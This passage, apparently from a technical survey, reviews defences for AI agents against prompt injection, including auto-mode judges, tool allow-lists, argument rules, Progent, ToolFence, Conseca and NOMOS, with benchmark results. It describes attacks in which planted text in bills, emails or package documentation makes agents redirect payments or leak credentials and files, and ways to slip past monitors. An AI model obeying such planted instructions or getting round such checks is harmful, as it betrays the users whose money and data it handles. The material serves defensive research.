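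The results are better evidence about training than about auto mode. If the average of 0.09% covers the same three Claude models at 720 attempts each, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models resisted almost every attack themselves, leaving auto mode little to block. In Codex, the review cut successful attacks from 137 to 42. OpenAI's model was weaker when it operated a browser through screenshots than when tools returned text.

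It is harder to say how far the result extends. The 720 attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. Counted by scenario, zero successes out of 72 is compatible with a weakness in up to 4% of similar scenarios. If all 720 attempts had been independent, zero successes would show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 0.4%.

Trajectory Labs also tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that it left out of the results. The attacks were therefore new to every model in the comparison, but the attacker had no chance to adapt them to Opus 5 or to auto mode. Gray Swan's trained attacker, which could practise on its target, was far more successful against the later Fable 5.1 system.

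The comparison between the companies has two limits. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to the web through its own browser tools, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and that version might do better.

### When the attacker gets past the judge

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve one action after another. He still objects that the judge let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of human reviewers, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He also describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. A software package's documentation instructs the agent to run a command that fetches some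 files before running the tests. The program this command fetches steals every file it can reach, but the command itself looks like normal preparation, so a judge that receives only the command has little evidence of danger.

A similar weakness appeared in practice within weeks. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack for which the security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed an 80% success rate. In the attack, Claude unknowingly ran malicious code from a downloaded archive. Willison reports that in a few runs the judge then blocked Claude's attempt to stop the malware. The judge had approved a harmful action, although Willison later agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed a planted instruction.

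Anthropic's reply to objections of this kind is that an injected instruction has to get past several obstacles. The probability of success is

P(the probe misses the text) × P(the agent obeys, given that miss) × P(the judge allows the call, given both).

If the three values are 20%, 5% and 10%, one attack in a thousand succeeds, although no single layer is especially reliable. Isolating the judge also helps, because the text that misled Claude never reaches it.

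The multiplication is sound, but an adaptive attacker searches for a text that makes all three probabilities high at once, rather than picking one at random. Willison's package may be one such text, because the probe could pass the instruction as harmless, Claude has a good reason to follow it, and the resulting command fits the user's task. If the judge doesn't see tool outputs, the attacker can't address it directly but can still influence what the command looks like.

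The isolation is also incomplete. According to Anthropic, the judge now receives the contents of CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for a project. Anthropic elsewhere lists this file among the places where an injected instruction could survive between sessions. An attacker who changed the file could influence both Claude and the judge.

Here too, repeated attempts raise the chance that a hijacked agent gets past the judge. If the judge had an independent 5.7% chance of missing each exfiltration attempt, at least one would get through 16% of the time in three attempts and 69% of the time in 20. Real attempts are not independent, since a judge will often give the same verdict on similar calls. The limits on refusals still help, because they bring in a person before the agent can try indefinitely. They help less when no person is present. In March, Anthropic ended unattended runs once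 they reached the limit, but according to the current documentation, the software now refuses the action and the agent carries on working.

In its documentation, Anthropic warns against using auto mode in place of review for sensitive operations. It also explains that if a user types "don't push", the judge will treat this as a prohibition, but the software may drop the instruction when it shortens a long conversation to save space. For a guarantee, Anthropic tells users to write a deny rule, which code enforces in every mode.

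A model that judges whether an action matches the user's intent can't detect some attacks. In a security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked the employee to run it. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, the action matched what the user had apparently asked for. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped this, such as denying it access to the credentials or blocking the upload whatever the user's intent.

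## How much a shorter tool list stops

An agent cannot misuse a tool that it does not have. If the developer of the bill-paying assistant removes send_email, no planted text can make it email the user's tax return to a stranger. But the assistant needs send_money to pay bills, so an attacker could still redirect a payment. How much a shorter list stops therefore depends on how often attacks need a tool that the user's task does not require.

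### Ways to narrow an agent's scope

The simplest method is to fix one tool list for the whole deployment. An assistant that only pays bills doesn't need send_email or get_webpage, and removing get_webpage also stops it from leaking data through web addresses. A general office assistant benefits less, because its list has to cover everything users might ask for.

A shorter tool list works better if the developer puts reading and writing in separate tools. If one "email" tool can both read and send messages, the developer has to grant the assistant both powers or neither. With separate read_email and send_email tools, the developer can grant one without the other.

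A tool list restricts only the agent's own software, but a narrow credential also makes the service refuse requests that the credential doesn't cover. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The program receives a token with one or more *scopes*, such as permission to read messages or make transfers. Picking the narrowest scope takes some care. Google publishes the scopes for 517 of its programming interfaces, and according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), any one of several scopes may authorise the same operation, so the developer has to choose between them.

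The main criticism in *Beyond OAuth* (2026) is that even a narrow scope covers a type of operation, not a particular one. For example, a token that permits transfers permits them to any account. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes OAuth extensions that can restrict a token further, by tying it to one service or attaching structured details of what the program may do. But Millstone, Akidau and colleagues point out in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) that these extensions only help if the service issuing the token knows the assignment and every service behind the tools can enforce it. If a user asks the assistant to pay a bill and the account number is in a file the assistant has not opened yet, nobody can write that number into the token.

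A model can also choose a separate list for each task, as in AgentDojo's *tool filter* defence. Before the agent starts work, a model receives the user's request and the available tools, and returns only the tools relevant to the task. It has not yet read any outside content, so text planted in an email or file cannot influence its choice. For the bill-paying request, it should return only read_file and send_money, which leaves the assistant with no tool for reading the attacker's email. The filter does not help if the attacker has altered the bill, or if the user asks the assistant to pay a bill that came by email.

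The list also depends on the request being genuine. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated prompt may ask for broader permissions than the user intended. This could happen when a user pastes in a stranger's text.

The most precise lists change from step to step. Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, divide tools into low-risk ones, which only read, and high-risk ones, which change something. At each step, the agent proposes its next calls and ordinary code sets the list:

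- If every proposed tool is low-risk, the agent gets all the low-risk tools.
- If every proposed tool is high-risk, the agent gets only the tools it proposed.
- If the proposal mixes the two, the agent gets the low-risk tools and has to propose the high-risk calls again later.

A model judge then approves or rejects each high-risk call. The judge relies on a short summary of progress, which a model writes from the user's request, the calls so far and their results.

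The code does not test whether the task needs a high-risk tool, so a hijacked assistant that proposed only send_email would get it. The judge would then have to stop the call, but the attacker's text could have influenced the summary the judge relies on.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, use a stricter condition. Their system withholds a risky tool until a trusted step, such as a confirmation from the user, has recorded that the action is authorised. The assistant would not have send_money until the user confirmed the payment. The attacker must not be able to tamper with the record, and the defence collapsed when Iyer and Babu allowed injected text to forge it.

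### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

A developer can tell the model which tools it may use, hide the other tools from it, or have the monitor refuse calls to them. Only a refusal by the monitor guarantees that a forbidden call will not run.

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested whether instructions stop a model from choosing forbidden tools. The 200 test requests were designed to draw the model towards those tools, for example by claiming to come from the chief financial officer. Although the prompt named every permitted tool and prohibited the rest, Llama 3.1 8B chose a forbidden tool in 4% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11.5% and Qwen 2.5 7B in 37%.

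These rates probably overstate the problem, because Uppala forced the models to call some tool every time. In a separate test, the models could decline requests that their permitted tools could not satisfy. Claude Haiku 4.5 then made a call in 1% of cases, Qwen in 65% and Llama in 87%. The manipulation was in the request itself, so the test does not measure how well the models resist text planted in emails or files.

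Hiding a tool removes its description from the model's input, so the model is less likely to call it. But a tool call is only text, and a model can write the name of a tool it was never shown. An attacker could supply the name send_email and the right arguments in an email. If the model then writes the call and the software runs the function with that name, the message goes out even though the tool was hidden.

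The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, does not prevent this mistake. Listing the available tools and calling one are separate requests, and according to *Governed MCP* (2026), the specification doesn't require a safety check before a call. Uppala therefore built a proxy that filters the list and checks permissions again when a call arrives. Millstone and colleagues also consider it insufficient to hide a tool that can still be called, and Iyer and Babu's guarantee holds only if enforcement happens at the call.

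### How well the tool filter worked

In the original 2024 tests, Debenedetti and colleagues found that the tool filter reduced attack success on GPT-4o from 47.7% with no defence to 7.5%. It worked because many of AgentDojo's user tasks only require reading, such as summarising emails, while the attacker's goal requires sending or changing something.

AgentDojo also describes two cases in which the filter fails. Sometimes the tools can't be chosen in advance, because the result of one call determines what the agent has to do next. In 17% of the test cases, the tools that the user's task needs are also enough for the attack. A third weakness, which AgentDojo did not test, appears when a user gives an agent several tasks in one conversation. For example, if the user asks for a summary of the mailbox on Monday and for a bill payment on Friday, text planted in an email could tell the agent to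 wait until it has send_money. Both tool lists are short, but the planted instruction is still in the context when send_money becomes available.

In later studies, the filter again stopped most attacks, but estimates of how much useful work it prevents differ. Shavit (2026) re-scored the published 2024 logs on 76 of the 97 user tasks for *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*. Betser and colleagues ran the filter again on a slightly newer GPT-4o, and Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) ran it on other models for *ToolFence*.

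| Test of the tool filter | Agent's model | Attack success without → with filter | Task completion without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 45.7% → 6.5% | 67.1% → 69.7% |
| Betser and colleagues | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 24.3% → 4.6% | 71.1% → 62.8% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 1.5% | 66.3% → 48.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% → 2.1% | 59.8% → 42.3% |

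Task completion here was measured without an attack. The attack rates can't be compared directly because Li and colleagues averaged over six styles of attack, while the other two rows use only the strongest one. The filter did not lower task completion in the 2024 logs, but it lowered it by between 8 and 18 percentage points in the newer tests, so a developer cannot assume that a tool list written by a model will leave task completion unchanged.

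In Betser and colleagues' own test, AgenTRIM did better than the filter: 2.3% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 77.1% of its tasks. No attacks succeeded in the workspace or travel environments, and 0.9% succeeded in banking. In Slack, 12.7% succeeded, mostly because of one injection that told the agent to visit a website. AgenTRIM classed get_webpage as a low-risk reading tool, so the call never reached the judge, and about half of these attempts succeeded.

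Betser and colleagues also varied the tools' risk labels. Attack success rose sharply when they labelled every tool low-risk, and task completion fell substantially when they labelled every tool high-risk. A tool list that changes from step to step therefore still depends on someone's decision about which tools can do harm.

### What further checks add to the list

Shavit's study, published in November 2026, is useful because it separates the effect of the list from the effect of stricter checks. A model writes the rules once for each task, and ordinary code then applies them to every call:

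1. GPT-5.2 receives the user's request, the agent's system prompt and the full tool catalogue, but no outside content. It writes an *intent graph*, which sets out the steps the task should need, the tools allowed at each step, any argument values that the request fixes, and any order that the steps must follow.
2. When the agent proposes a call, the code looks for a step that allows the tool and whose earlier steps are complete. If it finds none, it blocks the call.
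3. The code compares the arguments with the values fixed by the request. If they don't match, it flags the call for review.
4. The code simulates which further steps the call would unlock and blocks it if they include administrative actions. This check never stopped a malicious call in the tests.
5. The code flags a call that repeats text from another call that failed a check within the previous 30 seconds.

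In one test case, a user asks who else is invited to a networking event. The graph contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description includes a planted instruction to send an email. The undefended agent obeyed this instruction. The audit blocks the call because send_email is not in the graph.

For the bill-paying assistant, the graph would allow read_file with the named file, followed by send_money. It could not specify the recipient, because the user never gave an account number. If an attacker had changed the number in the bill, the audit would still allow the payment, because it would use an allowed tool at the right point and break no rule about arguments. In Shavit's graphs, 61% of the steps left arguments unconstrained.

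Shavit replayed logs of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was much easier to fool than current models, and did not run an agent with the audit in place. An attack counted as stopped if the audit would have flagged or blocked its first malicious call. Shavit used 21 tasks for development and reported results on the other 76, averaged over three graphs per task.

| Checks applied | Attack success | Harmless tasks with a flagged or blocked call | Harmless tasks with a blocked call |
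|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tool allow-list | 10.2% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Allow-list and argument rules | 5.5% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Allow-list and ordering | 8.1% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Full audit | 3.3% | 40.4% | 31.1% |

The allow-list alone provides about five sixths of the total reduction in attack success. The audit's other checks lower attack success by another 7 percentage points, but they raise the share of harmless tasks with a flagged or blocked call from 16% to 40%. Ordering has the worst trade-off, since adding it to the allow-list and argument rules lowers attack success by only 2.2 more points and nearly doubles the share of harmless tasks with a blocked call.

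The allow-list itself causes false alarms when a harmless run uses a tool that the graph left out. The list contained about four tools on average, from catalogues of 11 to 28, and about 15% of the harmless runs used a tool outside it. Some of those runs might have succeeded another way if the agent had tried again after a refusal. A replay cannot show this, so it may overstate how much the audit disrupts harmless runs. It may also overstate the protection, because a hijacked agent could try another route after a refusal.

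Many of the false alarms were harmless lookups, so Shavit tried exempting them from the audit. Of the 69 tools in AgentDojo, 44 only read the user's own data, such as files and calendars. An attacker gains nothing from making the agent search the user's mailbox unless the agent then sends or changes something, and the audit still checks that later step. Shavit therefore judged each attack by its first malicious call that was not such a lookup. By this measure, the full audit let through 2.0% of attacks with or without the exemption, but the exemption cut the share of harmless tasks with a blocked call from 31.1% to 23.2%.

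The exemption does not work for every tool that appears only to read data. When Shavit also exempted get_webpage, attack success rose from 2.0% to 5.8%, because a web address can carry data out. Shavit judged that the best compromise was to use the allow-list and argument rules, leave out ordering, and exempt lookups of the user's own data. This version let 4.3% of attacks through. It blocked a call in 8.8% of harmless tasks and flagged or blocked something in 25.4% of them.

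Shavit then added a *reviewer model*, also GPT-5.2, which can release a call that the code has stopped. It receives the user's request, the graph, the earlier calls and the reason for the flag, but no tool outputs. It can also run small pieces of code, for example to test whether a recipient's name appears in the request. If any error occurs, the flag stays in place.

With the full audit, the reviewer released 23 of 73 harmless calls and 1 of 238 malicious ones. The malicious call it released was an email search, and the audit would still have caught the later attempt to send something. In the version Shavit preferred, the reviewer released 7 of 28 harmless calls and none of 226 harmful ones. The share of harmless tasks with a flagged or blocked call fell from 27.6% to 21.1%, based on one graph per task.

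Shavit's design gives a model less power than Claude Code's auto mode does. The auto mode judge decides most of the dangerous calls, while Shavit's reviewer only handles calls that fixed checks have already stopped. If an attacker fools the reviewer, that call is at worst treated as if there were no audit. Like the auto mode judge, the reviewer cannot verify where an account number came from. Shavit did not test attacks written to persuade the reviewer, and the call arguments it receives may contain the attacker's words.

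Shavit's results are close to those of AgentDojo's much simpler tool filter. On the same 76 tasks, the filter allowed 6.5% of attacks (95% confidence interval 4.0% to 9.3%), and Shavit's allow-list alone allowed 9.6% (5.9% to 13.5%) when measured at the harmful step. Shavit's full audit allowed 2.0%, but that figure comes from a replay, while the filter's comes from live runs, and Shavit does not claim to have beaten the filter. The firmer finding is that most of the protection in both systems comes from a list of relevant tools written before the agent reads anything.

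### Attacks that need no extra tool

Li and colleagues have since broken down the 2024 estimate that 17% of attacks could use the task's own tools. For all 629 of AgentDojo's original cases, they compared the calls that the user task requires with those that the attack requires.

| Environment | Attack needs an extra tool | Attack misuses a needed tool | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 222 | 18 | 0 |
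| Slack | 86 | 19 | 0 |
| Travel | 114 | 6 | 20 |
| Banking | 102 | 42 | 0 |
| Total | 524 | 85 | 20 |

The unclear cases are mostly attacks that only try to stop the agent from working and need no tool. Adding them to the 85 gives 17% of the total, which probably explains the earlier figure.

A list containing exactly the tools each task needs would make 524 of these attacks impossible and leave 85 (14%) possible. In banking, 29% would remain possible. The tool filter's measured attack rates are below 14% only because models ignored or failed to complete some of the attacks that remained possible. Li and colleagues tested the two groups separately and found that the filter greatly reduced attacks that needed an extra tool but was noticeably weaker against those that misused a tool the task needed.

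A shorter tool list may stop a smaller share of real attacks than of AgentDojo's, because many AgentDojo cases pair a task with an attack that an attacker would never choose for it. Someone who knows that an assistant pays bills has no reason to plant an instruction to delete calendar entries. They would plant a false account number, which needs only the tools that the assistant must have to pay bills. The 524 cases therefore show which attacks a short list can make impossible, but not how many it would stop once attackers know about the list.

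Supporters of fixed checks are right that a short tool list gives a firm guarantee with little work from the developer, provided that the monitor refuses calls to any tool not on the list. The guarantee covers only the tools left off the list. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their system does not prevent "bad arguments to an authorized tool", and no tool list prevents them.

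## Whether rules on arguments can capture what the user asked for

A monitor has to check the recipient to tell the attacker's payment from the electricity company's. This takes an *argument rule*, which is a rule on the values inside a tool call, such as the recipient, amount, path or address. Code can easily compare two account numbers, but it is hard to know which one is right, because the user only asked the assistant to pay the bill in a file.

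### Six kinds of argument rule

| Rule | Example for send_money | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Type and range limit | The amount is a number between $0 and $200 | Payments to anyone |
| Allow-list of values | The recipient is one of three approved payees | Payments to the wrong payee on the list |
| Comparison after normalising | The monitor removes spaces from the account number before comparing it | Mistakes in the list itself |
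| Spending budget | Payments total at most $300 a day | Wrong payments that stay under the total |
| One-use permission | The assistant may pay once | An error in that one payment |
| Provenance rule | The recipient's account appears in the bill the user named | A false account number in the bill |

A monitor can check range limits, allow-lists and normalised comparisons using only the call itself. It also needs a record of earlier calls to enforce a budget or a one-use permission. A provenance rule requires a record of where each value came from, such as the user's request or an outside email.

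### Three calls against one policy

A short policy for the request "Please pay the bill in bill-december.txt" could combine several of these rules:

1. Allow read_file for bill-december.txt.
2. Allow read_email.
3. Allow send_money once, if the recipient's account and the amount both appear in the text of that file and the amount is at most $200.
4. Refuse everything else.

Suppose the model reads the bill and the attacker's email and obeys the email. After a refusal, it pays the right account and then tries to pay the same bill again.

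| Proposed call | Account in the bill? | Amount acceptable? | Payments left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 to the attacker | No | Yes | 1 | Refused |
| $120 to the electricity company | Yes | Yes | 1 | Executed |
| $120 to the electricity company again | Yes | Yes | 0 | Refused |

A range limit alone would have let all three payments through. A list of approved payees would have stopped the first but not the third.

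The policy still assumes two things about what the user meant, that the account number should come from the bill and that one bill means one payment. Rule 3 would block the correct payment if the electricity company really had changed banks and announced it by email, and it would allow a payment to the wrong account if the attacker had altered the file.

### Why careless string comparison fails

If a monitor and a tool interpret the same argument string differently, the monitor can approve one action while the tool carries out another. For example, a check that an email address contains the company's domain name may accept an address at a longer domain that includes it. A check that a file path begins with a permitted folder may miss a later part of the path that leads back out of the folder. Some tools accept several recipients in one field, so a check that finds an approved recipient may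 overlook the others.

A monitor should parse the argument the same way the tool will, convert it to a standard form and check the whole value against the rule. It should reject anything it cannot parse. It should pass the standard form to the tool, so that both work from the same value.

In November 2026, Aljumaily and colleagues measured how much this care matters. Their test environment has 13 tasks and 12 tools. They wrote 33 variants of harmful calls, all of which would work without a defence, and counted how many each of four monitors would allow. The table also includes their results with two small open-weight models, which faced only fixed attacks.

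| Monitor | Variants admitted, out of 33 | Attack success, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Attack success, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 66% | 86% |
| Tool allow-list | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions for the specific task, plus a rule on confidential data | 1 | 1.3% | 7.7% |

With the two real models, the hardened checks did no better than the simple ones, because the models did not try different ways of writing the same argument. In a simulation, an attacker who did try this, given up to 25 attempts, succeeded in 85% of campaigns against the simple checks and 31% against the hardened ones. A check that compares arguments carelessly can therefore score well on a benchmark with fixed attacks.

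The strictest monitor also raised the smaller model's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 50% to 71% by blocking the unauthorised calls that the model often made by mistake.

The strictest monitor's low rates are partly a result of the experiment's design, as Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge, because its permissions were the same list that the scoring program used to decide which actions the user had authorised. The experiment shows how well a monitor enforces a correct list, but not how to obtain that list from a user's request.

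### How Progent writes and updates its rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write the list for each task. A Progent rule has four parts:

- an effect, which is either "allow" or "forbid"
- the name of a tool
- conditions on the arguments, such as an exact value, an upper limit, membership of a list or a text pattern
- a fallback, which determines what happens after a refusal

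A rule might allow send_money if the recipient is the electricity company's account and the amount is at most $200. When the agent proposes a payment, the monitor tests any "forbid" rules for send_money first and then the "allow" rules. It applies the first rule whose conditions hold and refuses the call if no rule applies.

The fallback can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return an error message to the model. Shi and colleagues mostly used the error message, which gives the reason for the refusal and repeats the user's task. An agent that has followed a planted instruction can then return to that task.

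The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside content. Often the request does not contain enough information. In one example from the paper, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The agent has to open the email before it learns that it must post a summary on Slack, and it then has to look up the user's Slack name. Progent therefore allows changes to the policy during the task:

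1. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need a change. At this point it receives the request and the call, but not the call's result.
2. If a change might be needed, the model reads the result and writes a new policy.
3. An *SMT solver* compares the old policy with the new one. This is a program that works out whether any values could satisfy a set of logical conditions.
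4. If the new policy only removes permissions, it takes effect immediately. If it would allow even one call that the old policy refused, it needs approval.

Let *A* be the set of calls the current policy allows, and *A′* the set the new policy would allow. The update narrows the policy if *A′* ⊆ *A* and expands it otherwise. The solver searches for a call in *A′* but not in *A*. If the payment limit falls from $200 to $150, no such call exists. If the limit rises to $250, a payment of $201 is such a call, so the update needs approval. The result does not depend on what text led the model to propose the change.

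This guarantees that the agent's permissions cannot grow without approval, but the permissions that remain may be the wrong ones. Suppose the first policy lets the assistant pay any account because the user gave no account number. Text planted by an attacker could cause the model to narrow the permission to the attacker's account. Because that update removes permissions, it would take effect without approval.

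Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on task completion, when the August 2024 version of GPT-4o both acted as the agent and wrote the policies. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that only steer the agent towards a different hotel, because the permissions the task needs also allow that booking. Progent first appeared in April 2025, and these figures come from a later revision of the paper.

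In this test, every expansion was approved automatically to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the 1.0% mainly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the policies, even after reading planted text. With updates switched off, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when a security-conscious reviewer checked the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to check.

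### How ToolFence ties a value to its source

Li and colleagues built ToolFence to stop attacks that use the right tool with the wrong argument. One of their own examples is a user who asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a bill file. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a separate model turns the request into a list of typed permissions. Each permission names a tool, the kind of effect it may have and the number of times the agent may use it. It also places one of three conditions on each argument:

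- A *fixed* argument must match a value in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- A *derived* argument must appear in the output of a particular tool during the current session.
- The agent may choose a *free* argument, because a bad value there would do no harm.

For the bill, the permission would let the agent use send_money once, with the recipient and the amount both derived from the output of read_file. This is close to rule 3 of the policy above.

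Ordinary code limits what the model can write into the list. To permit a side effect, the model must cite evidence in the user's request, and the code verifies that evidence. The code also replaces the model's description of each tool's effect with one from a developer-reviewed list, so an attacker can't influence the permissions by supplying a tool description that presents a payment tool as harmless.

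ToolFence tracks permissions in a *Petri net*, a type of diagram for modeling processes. A Petri net has places that hold tokens and transitions that move or consume them. In ToolFence, permissions are tokens in one place and tool outputs are tokens in another. The transition that executes a payment needs a permission token whose conditions match the call. A tool output can supply an account number for a derived argument, but no transition turns a tool output into a permission. So an email stating that the user has approved a payment doesn't change what the monitor allows.

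The net also handles the repeat payment. The monitor reserves the permission's single use before it sends the call. If the payment succeeds, the permission is used up. If the monitor confirms that no payment took place, the agent gets the use back. If the connection fails and nobody knows whether the payment went through, the use stays reserved until someone finds out.

The first list may lack a permission that the task really needs. ToolFence then follows these steps:

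1. The monitor refuses the call and records it as a proposal.
2. A second model reviews the missing permission. It receives the user's request and the tool's description, and learns where each argument would have to come from. Its prompt leaves out the proposed values and tells it to reject any permission that would let the agent invent a sensitive value, such as a recipient.
3. If the reviewer approves, code adds the permission with a limit on its use.
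4. The agent has to propose the call again, and the monitor checks the actual values.

On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max as the agent, ToolFence reduced attack success from 21.2% to 0%. Task completion without an attack fell by 2.0 percentage points, from 66.3% to 64.3%, while the tool filter had lowered it by 18 points for the same model. GPT-4.1-mini both wrote and reviewed ToolFence's permissions in these tests.

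Li and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using Llama 3.3 70B as the agent on Agent Security Bench (ASB), another set of simulated attacks. Removing the conditions on arguments raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the review of missing permissions hardly changed attack success, but it lowered task completion under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%. With no defence, the agent completed 40.1% of tasks under attack, so in this test it completed fewer tasks with a list that nobody could extend than with no defence.

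Another test used calls that a smaller model had proposed in AgentDojo's banking environment, with added calls at the wrong stage of a task and repeated uses of a permission. The permissions were then tightened one condition at a time.

| What the permission restricts | Unauthorised calls accepted |
|---|---|
| Tool only | 89% |
| Tool and source of the arguments | 85% |
| Tool, source and stage of the task | 45% |
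| Tool, source, stage and number of uses | 6% |

The system accepted every legitimate call at each level. The table shows that a call can have the right tool and an acceptable recipient and still be wrong. It does not show that provenance matters less than counting, because the size of each step depends on the calls that the researchers added. The wrong calls that passed the strictest level all came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's, and a rule that relies on the request cannot detect this.

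ToolFence did less well on AgentLAB, a benchmark in which the attacker spreads instructions over several records and makes a harmful step look like a normal part of the task. It cut attack success from 76.3% to 29.4% with Qwen3-max. Li and colleagues found that the reviewer sometimes approved permissions that were too broad because the harmful step seemed necessary. A tool output cannot create a permission, but it can lead the agent to ask for one, and a model then decides whether to grant it.

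### Who writes the rules

Developers and data owners can write rules by hand for risks they know in advance. Progent supports rules that apply to every task. For example, a company might forbid sending customer records outside the firm, while a developer restricts a sensitive tool and a user protects private files. The monitor applies these rules in order of priority, so a lower-priority rule affects only the calls that higher-priority rules leave open.

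People who know the system can also draw distinctions a model misses. On ASB, the policies a model wrote for Progent let through 3.9% of attacks, mostly because the attacker's tools closely resembled legitimate ones in name and description. Shi and colleagues then wrote policies by hand, using their knowledge of which tools to trust, and no attacks succeeded.

However, nobody can write such rules for every request. Deleting an email may be right when the user wants to clear out junk but wrong when the user wants a summary. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) therefore proposed Conseca, in which a model writes a policy for each request. Besides the request, the model receives only information that the developer trusts. In the prototype, this included the user's name, email addresses and the names of files and folders, but not the contents of emails or files. Ordinary code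 then applies the policy, and each rule comes with a written reason that a person can check.

The Conseca prototype was tested on a Linux computer with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 20 tasks. Without a policy, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks. With Conseca it completed 12.0, almost the same as the 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletions. Under a fixed policy that forbade all changes, it completed none.

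Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email from an employee that asked the agent to forward all messages about urgent security problems to a work address. The unprotected agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca allowed the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. An allow-list of work addresses could not have distinguished the two cases, because the address was the same in both.

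Tsai and Bagdasarian name two basic limits. The policy is only as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants, and the model cannot foresee actions that depend on content it is not allowed to read. For example, if the user asks the agent to do whatever a manager's email requests, the model has to write the policy without knowing what the email requests.

A model can also write a comparison that is too loose. In a sample policy from the paper, the rule for outgoing emails searches for "@work.com" anywhere in the recipient's address. As printed, it would accept an address at work.com.attacker.example, a different domain. According to the written reason beside the rule, the recipient must be one of the user's work contacts, so a reviewer who read only the reason would miss the mistake.

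Conseca keeps untrusted text away from the policy writer, but the agent still reads it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that a hijacked agent could work out what the policy allows and propose a series of calls that each look harmless but together achieve the attacker's goal. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their rules check one action at a time, and give the example of an agent that floods people's inboxes with individually permitted emails. Budgets and rules about the order of steps can stop some of these sequences if someone has anticipated them.

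### Compiling a written policy

Many organisations already have written policies for their staff. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, present a compiler that translates such a document into fixed checks. NOMOS is a product of their employer, the company Corners. The compiler works in four steps:

1. Code splits the document into clauses.
2. A model turns each clause into candidate rules. It must choose the conditions from a fixed vocabulary, and it repeats the work five times so that code can discard rules that appear in only a minority of the runs.
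3. Code checks whether each candidate can work with the available tools, and repairs or rejects those that cannot.
4. Code writes out the remaining rules, each with the clause it came from.

The third step, *static verification*, examines the rules without running the agent. It was needed because some of the rules were faulty. One clause required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got started. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent looked up a flight's status. Other rules tested arguments that their tools do not have.

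Such defects affected 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop. In a separate run with all the checks off, 8 of the compiler's 14 airline rules and 3 of its 5 shop rules could never work.

A rule can pass these checks and still have the wrong meaning. A telecoms policy required the agent to make sure that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time the policy allowed them. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying the rule over records of an agent working without it. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended well.

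The tests of the airline and shop rules used τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, with the open-weight model gemma-4-26B as the agent. Violations were counted using a separate set of handwritten rules. With the compiled rules in place, the share of the agent's changes that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The airline agent made a third as many changes as before but completed at least as many tasks, because many of the changes the rules blocked were mistakes. The compiled airline rules did no worse than 16 handwritten rules.

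### The same bill under three designs

Yu and colleagues also ran Progent and NOMOS on AgentDojo's banking tasks, again with gemma-4-26B. The results show what happens when the user does not state the value that a rule needs.

| Defence | Attack success | Task completion without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent, with policies written by the model | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0% | 70.8% |

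The difference in task completion between Progent and NOMOS is not statistically significant, because there were only 16 tasks. Of the 16 attacks that succeeded against Progent, 12 happened when the user asked the agent to pay a bill. In nine of these, the user said to pay it "like last month", and in the other three the user named a file, as in the running example. Neither kind of request contains an account number, so a policy based on the request could not specify the recipient.

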